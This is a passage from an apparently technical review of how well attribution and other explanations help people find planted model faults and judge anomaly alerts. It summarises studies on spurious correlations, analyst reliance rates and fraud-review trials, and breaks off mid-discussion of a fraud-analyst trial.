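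Suppose a software update changes the preprocessing by switching the two temperature sensors from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the cut-off stays the same. A harmless gap of 1.2 degrees Celsius becomes 2.16 degrees Fahrenheit, and the resulting score of 2.33 raises an alert. The attribution divides the score equally between the sensors, as it always does with squared errors. A developer would learn far more from the raw readings, 68 and 70.16. If a preprocessing change lowers the scores instead, as in the resizing experiment, there may be no alert to explain.

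Attributions are best suited to revealing the leaking identifier. Suppose a factory tests its detector on faults from a machine that arrived after the training period. The machine's serial number is higher than any in the training data, so the detector flags everything the machine does, faulty or not. The test result looks excellent, but an attribution that ranks the serial number first would expose the problem from a single alert.

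### Which bugs attributions revealed

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using image classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. They sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs the model receives in use. Then they planted examples of each and compared the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods.

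| Where the bug enters | Planted bug | What the heatmaps revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All birds on a sky background, all dogs on bamboo | Most highlighted the background |
| Training data | Wrong labels on 10% of images | Heatmaps looked much the same with right and wrong labels |
| Model | Random values in place of learned parameters, starting at the top layer | Several methods gave nearly unchanged heatmaps |
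| Inputs in use | Pictures of clothing given to models trained on other images | Some heatmaps looked like those of the right model |

The researchers used the structural similarity index to measure how alike two heatmaps look. The index is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For mislabelled images, the heatmaps of a correctly trained model and a wrongly trained one had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer would have had little chance of spotting the wrong label from either heatmap.

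The bird and dog classifier relied on the background, since it was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from 15 explanation methods with two reference answers. The stricter reference highlights the whole background and nothing else. The other is easier to match because it weights the background by the same method's heatmap for a picture without an animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against the easier reference. Against the stricter one, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored 0.06 and 0.08. Those two had the highest scores against the easier reference, so the evidence that they reveal this bug is weak.

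When the inputs were unfamiliar pictures of clothing, simple gradient heatmaps from the right model and from a model trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between the two models' pixel rankings was almost exactly 0. A person looking at the heatmaps could easily miss a difference that a program comparing the rankings would have detected.

The test with random parameters is a practical use of the scrambling test for faithfulness. If an explainer's output doesn't depend on a network's upper layers, a developer can't use it to find damage there.

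### What the 54 testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted, and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are some of the median ratings.

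| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. The same was true of the models with random parameters or unfamiliar inputs. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps for the model with misleading backgrounds highlighted something unexpected, but they were less decisive about this model, and some recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, it got the same median rating as the sound model.

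The researchers caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. Anomaly detection is often different, since a developer may not be able to tell from a row of sensor readings whether an alert is correct. The dog study doesn't show whether explanations would matter more in that situation or developers would find fewer of the faults.

### Known and unknown signals

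Unlike someone who planted a bug, the developer of a real model doesn't know where to look for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their next study, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, around this difference. A spurious signal is an input that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The researchers planted three such signals in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

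They first confirmed that each flawed model really relied on its signal. They took images that the model did not assign to the linked class, added the signal, and measured how often the model switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{linked class after adding the signal} \mid \text{another class before})$$

For example, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children before puberty. If adding the tag to 200 other X-rays makes the model classify 180 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

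They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model in four ways.

| Measure | Heatmap under test | Compared with | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Flawed model, tagged image | A heatmap of the tag alone | High |
| Cause for concern | Flawed model, untagged image | Sound model, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Sound model, tagged image | Flawed model, same image | Low |
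| False alarm against the reference | Sound model, tagged image | A heatmap of the tag alone | Low |

"Cause for concern" represents the case where a developer doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without it. If the flawed model's heatmaps look just like a sound model's, nothing will alert the developer. These are the similarities for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
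|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the reference | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it. The difference nearly vanished on the dog photographs, where the gradient heatmaps matched the tag more closely for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A developer who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted could easily have concluded that a sound model was flawed. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

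The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. By their own rule of thumb, though, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods produced different heatmaps for the flawed model and the sound one. But a developer would rarely have a sound copy of the model for comparison, and the heatmaps of two sound models might differ just as much.

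The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, TCAV gave similar results for the flawed and sound models. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the model was flawed and the chosen image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked images contained it too, but somebody had to know which image to choose.

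### Two hundred reviewers, with and without a warning

For the user study, the researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale as before, and a control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
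|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group that received a warning rejected the flawed model. The warning alone did not help, since the control group that received it rated the flawed model above the sound one.

Among people without a warning, each kind of explanation still lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the control group. With influential training images, the sound model also got a 3, so those reviewers seem to have become more doubtful in general, whereas SmoothGrad and TCAV produced a one-point gap between the sound and flawed models. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose reviewers all answered 3 might well deploy the model.

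### How the success stories can also be true

Explanations have helped researchers find real faults, including one classifier's reliance on the watermark on the horse photographs and another's use of background snow to recognise wolves. They have also helped in controlled tests. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment with an agent that played the game *Space Invaders* but received no information about its ship's position. Counterfactual explanations raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

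*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a test on missing values in a dataset. Participants were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 64.4% with a model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Both groups did significantly better than participants given LIME or only predictions.

These results are compatible with the failures because a developer has to come across the signal before recognising it. Suppose a developer inspects 20 explanations chosen at random. If a fifth of the images have a watermark, as the horse photographs did, the chance of seeing at least one is

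$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

If 2% of images contain a watermark, a random sample of 20 has about a 33% chance of including at least one that does. A developer who already suspects the watermark can instead pick 20 images that contain it. The viewer also has to recognize that the highlighted input is irrelevant, which is easy with snow but much harder with a blur.

Developers are more likely to find faults when they collect explanations from many cases. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that extracts the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. Language models that process audio describe each stretch in words, another language model lists recurring concepts, and a person checks the list. In tests on datasets with and without planted correlations, the method reliably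 uncovered faults such as a classifier's use of laughter to recognise applause.

The developer doesn't need to suspect laughter beforehand, but does need to recognise it as a problem. The method also depends on the language models being able to describe the sound, so it might never list a faint hum from one microphone.

Searching a large set of explanations for unusual ones has a similar limit. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual reasoning can be medically valid, so an expert often has to inspect it. This problem could be worse for anomaly detectors, because a good detector should respond to rare features.

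### Eighteen practitioners and a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners each spend an hour looking for planted bugs. The practitioners had to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready to deploy. They could use heatmaps, written lists of the features the model relied on, and expert notes on each species. They could also see which species the model confused with which.

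Some bugs caused visible mistakes. For example, gila woodpeckers always appeared with a cactus in the training photographs, so the model made mistakes on woodpeckers without one. With other bugs, the predictions were still correct. The model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which worked because the test photographs had water too.

The practitioners earned one point for identifying a bug and a suitable repair, or half a point for the bug alone. They averaged 3.5 points, and the best scored 7. They didn't consider that a correct prediction could rest on the wrong features (the Clever Hans effect) unless the researchers prompted them or they came across an example by chance. Explanations are supposed to expose this problem. Most practitioners started from the table of mistakes, where such a bug doesn't appear.

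Explanations also led to wrong diagnoses. One practitioner decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for other bugs. Some practitioners assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image must be a relevant feature.

The average of 3.5 doesn't measure how much the explanations helped, because every practitioner had them. Some bugs might have been just as easy to find from the photographs and the table of mistakes. After a period of free exploration, the researchers also discussed four specific failures with each participant, which would have raised the count.

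### Trials from 2025 and 2026

There seem to be no trials published in 2025 or 2026 in which researchers planted a fault in an anomaly detector and measured whether explanations helped developers find it. Recent studies of anomaly explanations have examined other questions. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, 32 people judged single verdicts, and the 13 users of the log-analysis chatbot rated its usefulness.

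The closest recent trial, in Weber's *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), planted two faults in Californian housing data for a model that predicts house prices. One replaced the incomes in a quarter of the records whose house values were above 200,000. The other swapped the names of two inputs, longitude and the number of households. Longitude was among the most important inputs and the number of households among the least, so after the swap the explanations showed latitude as very important but longitude as barely important.

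Of 21 participants, two found one of the faults with SHAP and one found a fault with LIME. Participants were still highly confident in the model. Two-thirds of them were computer science students. Nobody looked for the faults without an explainer, so the trial can't show whether SHAP and LIME helped slightly, hindered or made no difference. Weber suggests that such tools may mainly confirm what experienced developers already suspect.

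*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) has a better design for measuring whether explanations help. Its 21 participants chose repairs for four real faults in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each participant had an automatic diagnosis for two faults and only the usual logs and outputs for the other two. Comparing each person's choices with and without a diagnosis is important when developers differ as much as those in Balayn's study did. However, every scenario contained a fault, so the design can't measure false alarms.

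### Error rates by subgroup

Developers can find some faults without an explainer by comparing error rates across groups of cases. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a classifier that found 86.6% of the tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% of those in photographs without people.

That gap doesn't prove that the classifier relies on people, since rackets without people may be harder to see for other reasons. Plumb and colleagues covered up the people in photographs that contained both, which changed the prediction 63% of the time. A heatmap of one such photograph could have misled a developer by suggesting that the person didn't matter. Yet the classifier missed the racket when the person was removed, and still reported a racket when only the racket was removed.

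For an anomaly detector, the equivalent is a table of false alarms by machine, site or time of day. Suppose a detector raises 500 false alarms on 10,000 normal readings.

| Shift | Normal readings | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Night | 2,000 | 420 | 21% |

The overall rate of 5% doesn't show the serious problem at night. A developer can produce this table in minutes from records the factory already keeps, whereas reading 500 explanations could take days. The table doesn't show what is different about the night shift, but a few explanations of night-time alerts might suggest an answer.

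Testing by subgroup can still miss unknown signals, because somebody has to choose the groups. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that group labels specify in advance which correlation to avoid, and that they miss subtle cues such as particular pixels. Plumb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing every pair of object types, but they need an outline of every object in every image. Missed anomalies are also harder to count than false alarms, because there are rarely enough labelled anomalies to divide into groups.

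Software can automatically search for subgroups of data on which a model performs poorly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested such tools with 15 people and found preliminary evidence that they help more than looking at a random sample of errors. But a plausible description of a subgroup can mislead here too. Even if "birds on water" fits most images in a subgroup where the model performs poorly, the model may do well on other images of birds on water.

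In a seeded-fault trial, the developers without explanations should have the raw cases and a table of errors by subgroup. If they have only the alerts, explanations may appear useful for finding faults that developers would have found sooner with a simple table.

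## Measuring whether trust tracks the detector's correctness

A developer who suspects a fault can change the input and rerun the detector, but an analyst with a queue of alerts has to decide on each one quickly and may never find out whether the decision was right. An explanation improves the analyst's decisions if it leads them to act on more of the correct alerts or dismiss more of the false alarms. But it can also make them trust every alert more, including the wrong ones.

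### What people report and what they do

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. It doesn't always match reliance, which is behaviour, such as sending out a repair team because the detector raised an alert. A technician who distrusts a detector may still act on all its alerts because the company requires it, and one who trusts it may check every alert out of habit.

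*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan et al., 2022) evaluates an assistant that helps spacecraft crews deal with anomalies. Over 70% of participants considered it reliable and trustworthy, and the average workload score fell from about 66 without the assistant to 46 with it. The lower workload is a benefit in itself, but the trust rating, like those for the log-analysis chatbot, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the assistant was right.

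Bharos (2022), in *To Err Is AI!*, uses "misuse" for relying on a system when it performs poorly and "disuse" for rejecting its output when it is correct. Appropriate reliance means following the detector when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

### Following correct alerts and false alarms

For alerts, two rates measure this:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\text{correct alerts followed}}{\text{all correct alerts}} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{false}} = \frac{\text{false alarms followed}}{\text{all false alarms}}$$

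The ideal values are 100% and 0%. An analyst who acts on every alert scores 100% on both, and one who ignores the detector scores 0% on both.

Suppose analysts without explanations act on 75% of correct alerts and 40% of false alarms, while analysts with explanations act on 95% and 90%. The explanations have made analysts more willing to act but worse at telling correct alerts from false alarms, since the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 5.

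The effect on the number of right decisions depends on how many of the alerts are correct. The table gives averages for 100 alerts.

| | 80 correct, no explanations | 80 correct, explanations | 10 correct, no explanations | 10 correct, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts followed | 60 | 76 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms dismissed | 12 | 2 | 54 | 9 |
| Right decisions | 72 | 78 | 61.5 | 18.5 |

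When 80 of the 100 alerts are correct, the explanations raise the number of right decisions from 72 to 78, which is still fewer than the 80 an analyst would get right by acting on every alert without reading it. When only 10 are correct and the same analysts behave the same way, the explanations lower the number of right decisions from 61.5 to 18.5.

If $p$ is the share of alerts that are correct, the explanations change the share of right decisions by

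$$0.20\,p - 0.50\,(1-p)$$

The first term is the gain on correct alerts and the second is the loss on false alarms. They cancel when $p$ is about 71%, so in this example explanations help only if more than about 71% of alerts are correct. The bank's fraud model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* has a precision of 0.71, so it would be almost exactly at that point.

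Counting right decisions treats missing an anomaly and investigating a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. With 10 correct alerts, the explanations lead analysts to catch 2 more anomalies and investigate 45 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing an anomaly is more than 22.5 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, which could be true of cracks in a turbine blade. But if misses are that bad, it would be better still to act on every alert, which requires no explanations and catches the remaining half an anomaly for 9 more false alarms.

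### Why rare anomalies matter

Most of a good detector's alerts can be wrong when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on only 1% of normal cases. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases as anomalies become rarer, with the last column calculated from these rates.

| Anomalies | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct | Change in right decisions per 100 alerts |
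|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | +14 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | −17 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | −44 |

The detector is equally good in every row. Only the number of anomalies changes, and this changes the effect of an explanation that makes people more willing to act. The supernova search described by Pruzhinskaya and colleagues was near the bottom of this range, with about one promising object for every twenty outliers the team inspected.

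A trial in which most alerts are correct can therefore lead evaluators to choose an explanation that would do harm in use. An explanation that makes people more sceptical may look bad in such a trial but do well in a control room where most alerts are false.

A trial that copies the real proportions of correct alerts and false alarms can give an imprecise estimate of how analysts handle correct alerts. If each analyst reviews 100 alerts and 10 are correct, the rate of right decisions on correct alerts is based on 10 decisions. For one analyst with a true rate of 75%, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for the rate on the 90 false alarms. Researchers can include extra correct alerts to measure the first rate more precisely, then use the real proportions to calculate how many decisions would be right in practice.

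This calculation assumes that people behave the same way when anomalies are common as when they are rare. They may not, because somebody who has seen ten correct alerts in a row has less reason to check the eleventh. At least part of a trial should therefore use a realistic mix of normal and anomalous cases.

### Spacecraft anomalies at three levels of accuracy

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to an AI agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses, measured the time taken, and surveyed participants on trust, mental workload, confidence and situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on).

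Performance, trust, confidence and situation awareness were all higher with explanations. The agent's accuracy significantly affected performance, workload and confidence, but not trust or situation awareness.

The performance result is encouraging because the task was to diagnose anomalies, and the researchers could check the answers. The trust result is concerning because explanations raised trust, while the agent's quality, which should matter most, had no significant effect on it.

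Trust may still have been related to accuracy, because the study split thirty people into three groups of ten and could have missed a difference between them. With groups of that size, two groups have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test of explanations was more sensitive because each person took part with and without them. Each person also worked at only one accuracy level, so someone with the poor agent had no better one to compare it with.

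If people perform better with a more accurate agent, that isn't evidence that they rely on it appropriately. Someone who accepts every recommendation without judging it will be right 90% of the time with an agent that is 90% accurate, and 50% of the time with one that is 50% accurate.

Average trust can also hide whether people separated correct recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose half of an agent's recommendations are correct. One user rates trust in the correct ones at 5 out of 5 and in the wrong ones at 1, while another rates everything at 3. Both average 3, but only the first user knows when to follow the agent. To detect this difference, researchers need to record trust or reliance for each recommendation and compare the results for correct and wrong ones.

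The team's next experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), came closer to this by measuring both trust and reliance when the agent's diagnosis was either fairly certain or very uncertain. Participants had one session with basic explanations, which gave likelihoods in words, and one with advanced explanations, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. Results on all measures declined significantly under high uncertainty. The advanced explanations were particularly good at improving performance in those cases.

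It makes sense for users to rely less on uncertain diagnoses if they are wrong more often. But uncertain diagnoses can still be right, and a stated likelihood gives users no warning when a confident diagnosis is wrong.

### Effective and misleading explanations in factory inspection

The user study in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* recorded whether each verdict was right. Its 32 participants gave 582 responses about three systems. CONVAD, the paper's own system, lists visible features that influenced the verdict, such as a hole or an uneven tone. The other two, Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT, use language models to write their explanations.

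The researchers sorted the responses into three classes, one of which was the misleading explanations.

| Was the explanation at least partly helpful? | Participant's judgement of the verdict | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct, whether the verdict was right or wrong | Effective |
| Yes | Mistaken, whether the verdict was right or wrong | Misleading |
| No | Any | Useless |
| Any | Unsure | Useless |

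An explanation therefore counts as effective if it helped someone reject a wrong verdict, a benefit that a survey about trust would have missed. These results are shares of all responses for each system.

| System | Effective | Misleading | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

If the responses were split about evenly between the systems, there were roughly 6 misleading explanations from CONVAD, 23 from Anomaly-OV and 35 from AnomalyGPT. When participants found an explanation at least partly helpful and weren't unsure, the judgement was correct 96% of the time for CONVAD, 84% for Anomaly-OV and 64% for AnomalyGPT.

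The paper describes a misleading explanation as one that convinced the user to trust a wrong prediction. Its formula also counts those that accompanied the rejection of a right one, so the misleading rate combines two errors:

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \times P(\text{helpful and accepted} \mid \text{wrong}) \;+\; P(\text{right verdict}) \times P(\text{helpful and rejected} \mid \text{right})$$

The first term depends on how often the system is wrong. If participants accepted every verdict and called every explanation helpful, a system that is wrong 3% of the time would have a misleading rate of 3%, and one that is wrong 12% of the time would have a rate of 12%. Those figures are very close to the results for CONVAD and Anomaly-OV, although such participants would never notice an error. The researchers let each system make its natural share of mistakes, so the ranking may partly reflect which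 system was right more often.

They could separate the two effects with their existing data by reporting how often participants accepted correct verdicts and how often they accepted incorrect ones. These would be the two rates from the alert example, extended to verdicts that a product is normal. Including those verdicts is important in a factory because an inspector who over-relies on the system can pass a defective part as well as reject a sound one.

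Participants also saw mostly different photographs for each system, with only 7.7% of images reused, and Anomaly-OV was the only one of the three without heatmaps. The study had no group without explanations, so some of the "effective" explanations may have accompanied defects that anyone would have spotted. The participants were graduate students and researchers, not inspectors.

The results are still useful for choosing between complete systems, because a factory manager cares how often inspectors are misled, whether by the detector or by its explanations. Choosing between explanation formats would require researchers to attach each format to the same verdicts on the same photographs.

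### When an explanation reveals a mistake and people still miss it

An explanation could help people overrule a wrong output by showing that the system misread the evidence. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested this idea with job applications instead of anomalies. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for an office job and rated how well each one suited it, from 0% to 100%, after an algorithm had given its own rating. The algorithm's rating was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

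Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, including work experience, final grade and English skills, had influenced the rating. When the algorithm's rating was too low, the researchers also lowered the bars. In one example, the chart showed a strong negative influence for the final grade and a negative one for English, although the CV described an above-average grade and fluent English. Participants who compared the chart with the CV should have noticed that something was wrong.

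The researchers measured reliance by how far participants' ratings were from the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm rates an applicant at 20% and the true figure is 60%. A participant who answers 45% is 25 points from the algorithm's rating, a substantial correction, but still 15 points too low.

People noticed the inaccurate ratings to some extent. On average, they stayed within about 15 points of the accurate ratings and moved about 27 points away from the inaccurate ones. They also reported slightly less trust in the inaccurate ratings, at 2.53 out of 5 compared with 2.97 for the accurate ones.

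The charts made no significant difference to how closely people followed accurate ratings, but people who saw them stayed significantly closer to inaccurate ones (p = 0.003). In the alert example, this corresponds to raising the rate for false outputs without raising it for correct ones. People who saw the charts also felt they understood the algorithm better, with an average of 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 without charts.

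A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem, because reliance had changed while reported trust had not. Seeing the charts had a correlation of −0.01 with reported trust in the inaccurate ratings and a small but significant correlation of −0.17 with distance from those ratings.

Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect, that the charts would make inaccurate ratings more surprising and so easier to reject, but they found no sign of this. They found the harmful effect in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after their planned test had failed. They report p < 0.001 for the difference between the charts' effects on accurate and inaccurate ratings, but their test statistic, F = 7.40, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. The difference is still significant, but because the analysis was exploratory, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

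People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and not examine its content. Or they may have treated each low bar as additional evidence against the applicant. Showing another group placebo charts with random bars would help decide between these interpretations. If that group stayed just as close to the inaccurate ratings, the content of the real charts couldn't have been responsible.

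The charts correctly showed that the algorithm had marked the applicant down for grades and English. An attribution for an anomaly detector can likewise be faithful and show that most of the anomaly score came from a normal reading. A faithful attribution gives the analyst a chance to catch the error, but the analyst still has to compare the attribution with the raw data.

The study's design limits how far this carries over. The inaccurate ratings were all too low by the same large amount, and participants saw them in one block of three. The "true" ratings were the average opinions of six graduate students. About 40% of the participants had experience selecting applicants, and the main results were similar when the researchers controlled for it.

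### An exercise in finding the system's mistakes

If people don't look for errors by themselves, training might teach them to. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with hotel reviews. Participants had to say whether a review was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. A language model gave advice, and LIME highlighted the ten words that had most influenced that advice.

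Participants decided on each review alone before they saw the advice, then gave a final answer. This design removes an ambiguity in the simple alert example. An analyst who acts on a correct alert may have followed the detector, or may have recognised the anomaly without it. With a first answer on record, researchers can restrict the two rates to cases where the person and the system disagreed:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched to correct advice}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice correct}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept own correct answer}}{\text{first answer correct, advice wrong}}$$

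RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Higher is better for both. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer on 8 reviews where the advice is correct, and switches to the correct answer on 3 of them. RAIR is 3/8, or about 0.38. If the same person starts with a correct answer on 5 reviews where the advice is wrong and keeps it on 3, RSR is 3/5, or 0.6.

Using this design for anomaly detection would require analysts to judge cases before learning whether the detector had flagged them. The trial would also have to include unflagged cases, because otherwise a case's presence would reveal that it had been flagged.

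The 234 participants judged ten reviews, then eight more, then another ten. For three of the four groups, the middle eight were a debugging exercise in which participants corrected the highlighted words, said whether the advice was right, and got feedback on both. One of these groups saw the system's better examples first, one saw its worse examples first, and one saw them in random order. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

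Here are the averages for the three groups that did the exercise.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The exercise was supposed to improve both rates, but both went down. The advice was right on eight reviews out of ten, so participants would have scored 80% by always following it. They estimated that it was right about six times out of ten, and this estimate hardly changed after the exercise.

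Only the fall in correct answers was statistically significant. The largest change in RAIR, from 0.43 to 0.29, occurred in the group that saw the worst examples first, but a follow-up test did not confirm it. The four groups, including the one without the exercise, also did not differ significantly. People may therefore have relied on the system less because they were tired, or because they had formed their own habits by the second set. The study gives good reason to doubt that the exercise improved reliance, and much weaker evidence that the exercise reduced it.

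RSR was especially hard to measure because each set of ten reviews contained only two with wrong advice. A participant's RSR could therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it couldn't be calculated if their first answers to both of those reviews were wrong.

The design of the exercise may help explain why it failed. Half of its advice was wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task, so it made the system look worse than it was. He, Bharos and Gadiraju suggest that an early bad impression can make people reject good advice. An exercise for analysts that used mostly correct alerts could make the detector look better than it is, because their real queue might contain mostly false ones.

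The feedback on highlighted words also taught participants to judge whether a highlight was plausible rather than whether it was faithful to the model. The researchers chose the "right" highlights using guidelines on how deceptive reviews are written. If LIME marked "Hotel" as a sign of deception, they told participants that the word was usually neutral. But the language model may have treated it as a sign of deception, in which case the original highlight was faithful. Participants who corrected it learned more about fake reviews than about when the system makes mistakes.

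Teaching people how accurate a system is may not be enough either. He, Buijsman and colleagues used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy in a loan prediction task. The analogies made the accuracy easier to understand, but people still relied on the system too little. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability. An analyst who knows that a detector is right 80% of the time also needs to know their own accuracy without it to use that figure well.

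### A framework that aims for higher trust

Some researchers treat higher trust as the goal. *Enhancing trust through a human-center evaluation framework from an accessibility perspective* (2026) presents GADTrust, a visual tool for non-experts who use detectors on graphs, which are networks of connected items, such as accounts linked by payments. The tool is designed to make results easy to understand, let users check them interactively, and respond quickly. The paper's main conclusion is that GADTrust helps users build trust in the detector's results.

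Building trust is a reasonable aim if users reject good results because they don't understand them. A compliance officer who ignores correct alerts about money laundering, for example, would make better decisions if they trusted the alerts more. But if success is measured by higher trust, a tool that makes false alarms convincing will score as well as one that makes correct alerts understandable. It could even score higher, since users may distrust false alarms more at first, which leaves more room for trust to rise.

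The interactive checks could prevent this, because a user who can inspect the surrounding payments may find a harmless reason for an alert. Part of their benefit would be lower trust. Researchers could test GADTrust by connecting it to a sound detector and one they had deliberately damaged, without telling users which was which. Users should follow the sound detector more often than they would without the tool, and the damaged one less often. If they follow both more often, the tool has made the detectors more persuasive without helping users tell them apart.

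## Running a trial with professional analysts

Hotel reviews and job applications are convenient for studying trust, but people who review alerts for a living have habits and knowledge that volunteers lack. Two trials tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, using real payments to a large online retailer. Both trials were application-grounded, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms.

Both trials used a supervised fraud classifier, so the results apply to anomaly detectors only by analogy. The analysts' work is fairly similar in both settings, because they review a queue of flagged cases, most of them harmless, and have to decide quickly. The models differ more. A fraud score estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, which is what the analysts want to know, whereas an anomaly score measures only how unusual the payment is.

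### A first trial with half the payments fraudulent

The retailer automatically approves payments with low fraud scores and declines those with high ones. Analysts review the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the three analysts reviewed 1,300 of these payments. For the first 200 they saw only the payment's details, and for the next 200 they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900 they saw the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which listed the six features that had influenced the score most.

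About half of the payments were fraudulent, so approving everything would have been right about 50% of the time. The last column of the table shows what the accuracy would have been with 15% fraud, the real rate among the payments that analysts review.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment | Accuracy with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
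| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77.0% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72.1% |
| Also LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80.5% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78.1% |
| Also SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79.5% |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. The loss of accuracy was statistically significant at their cut-off of 0.10 (p = 0.08), but the recovery was not.

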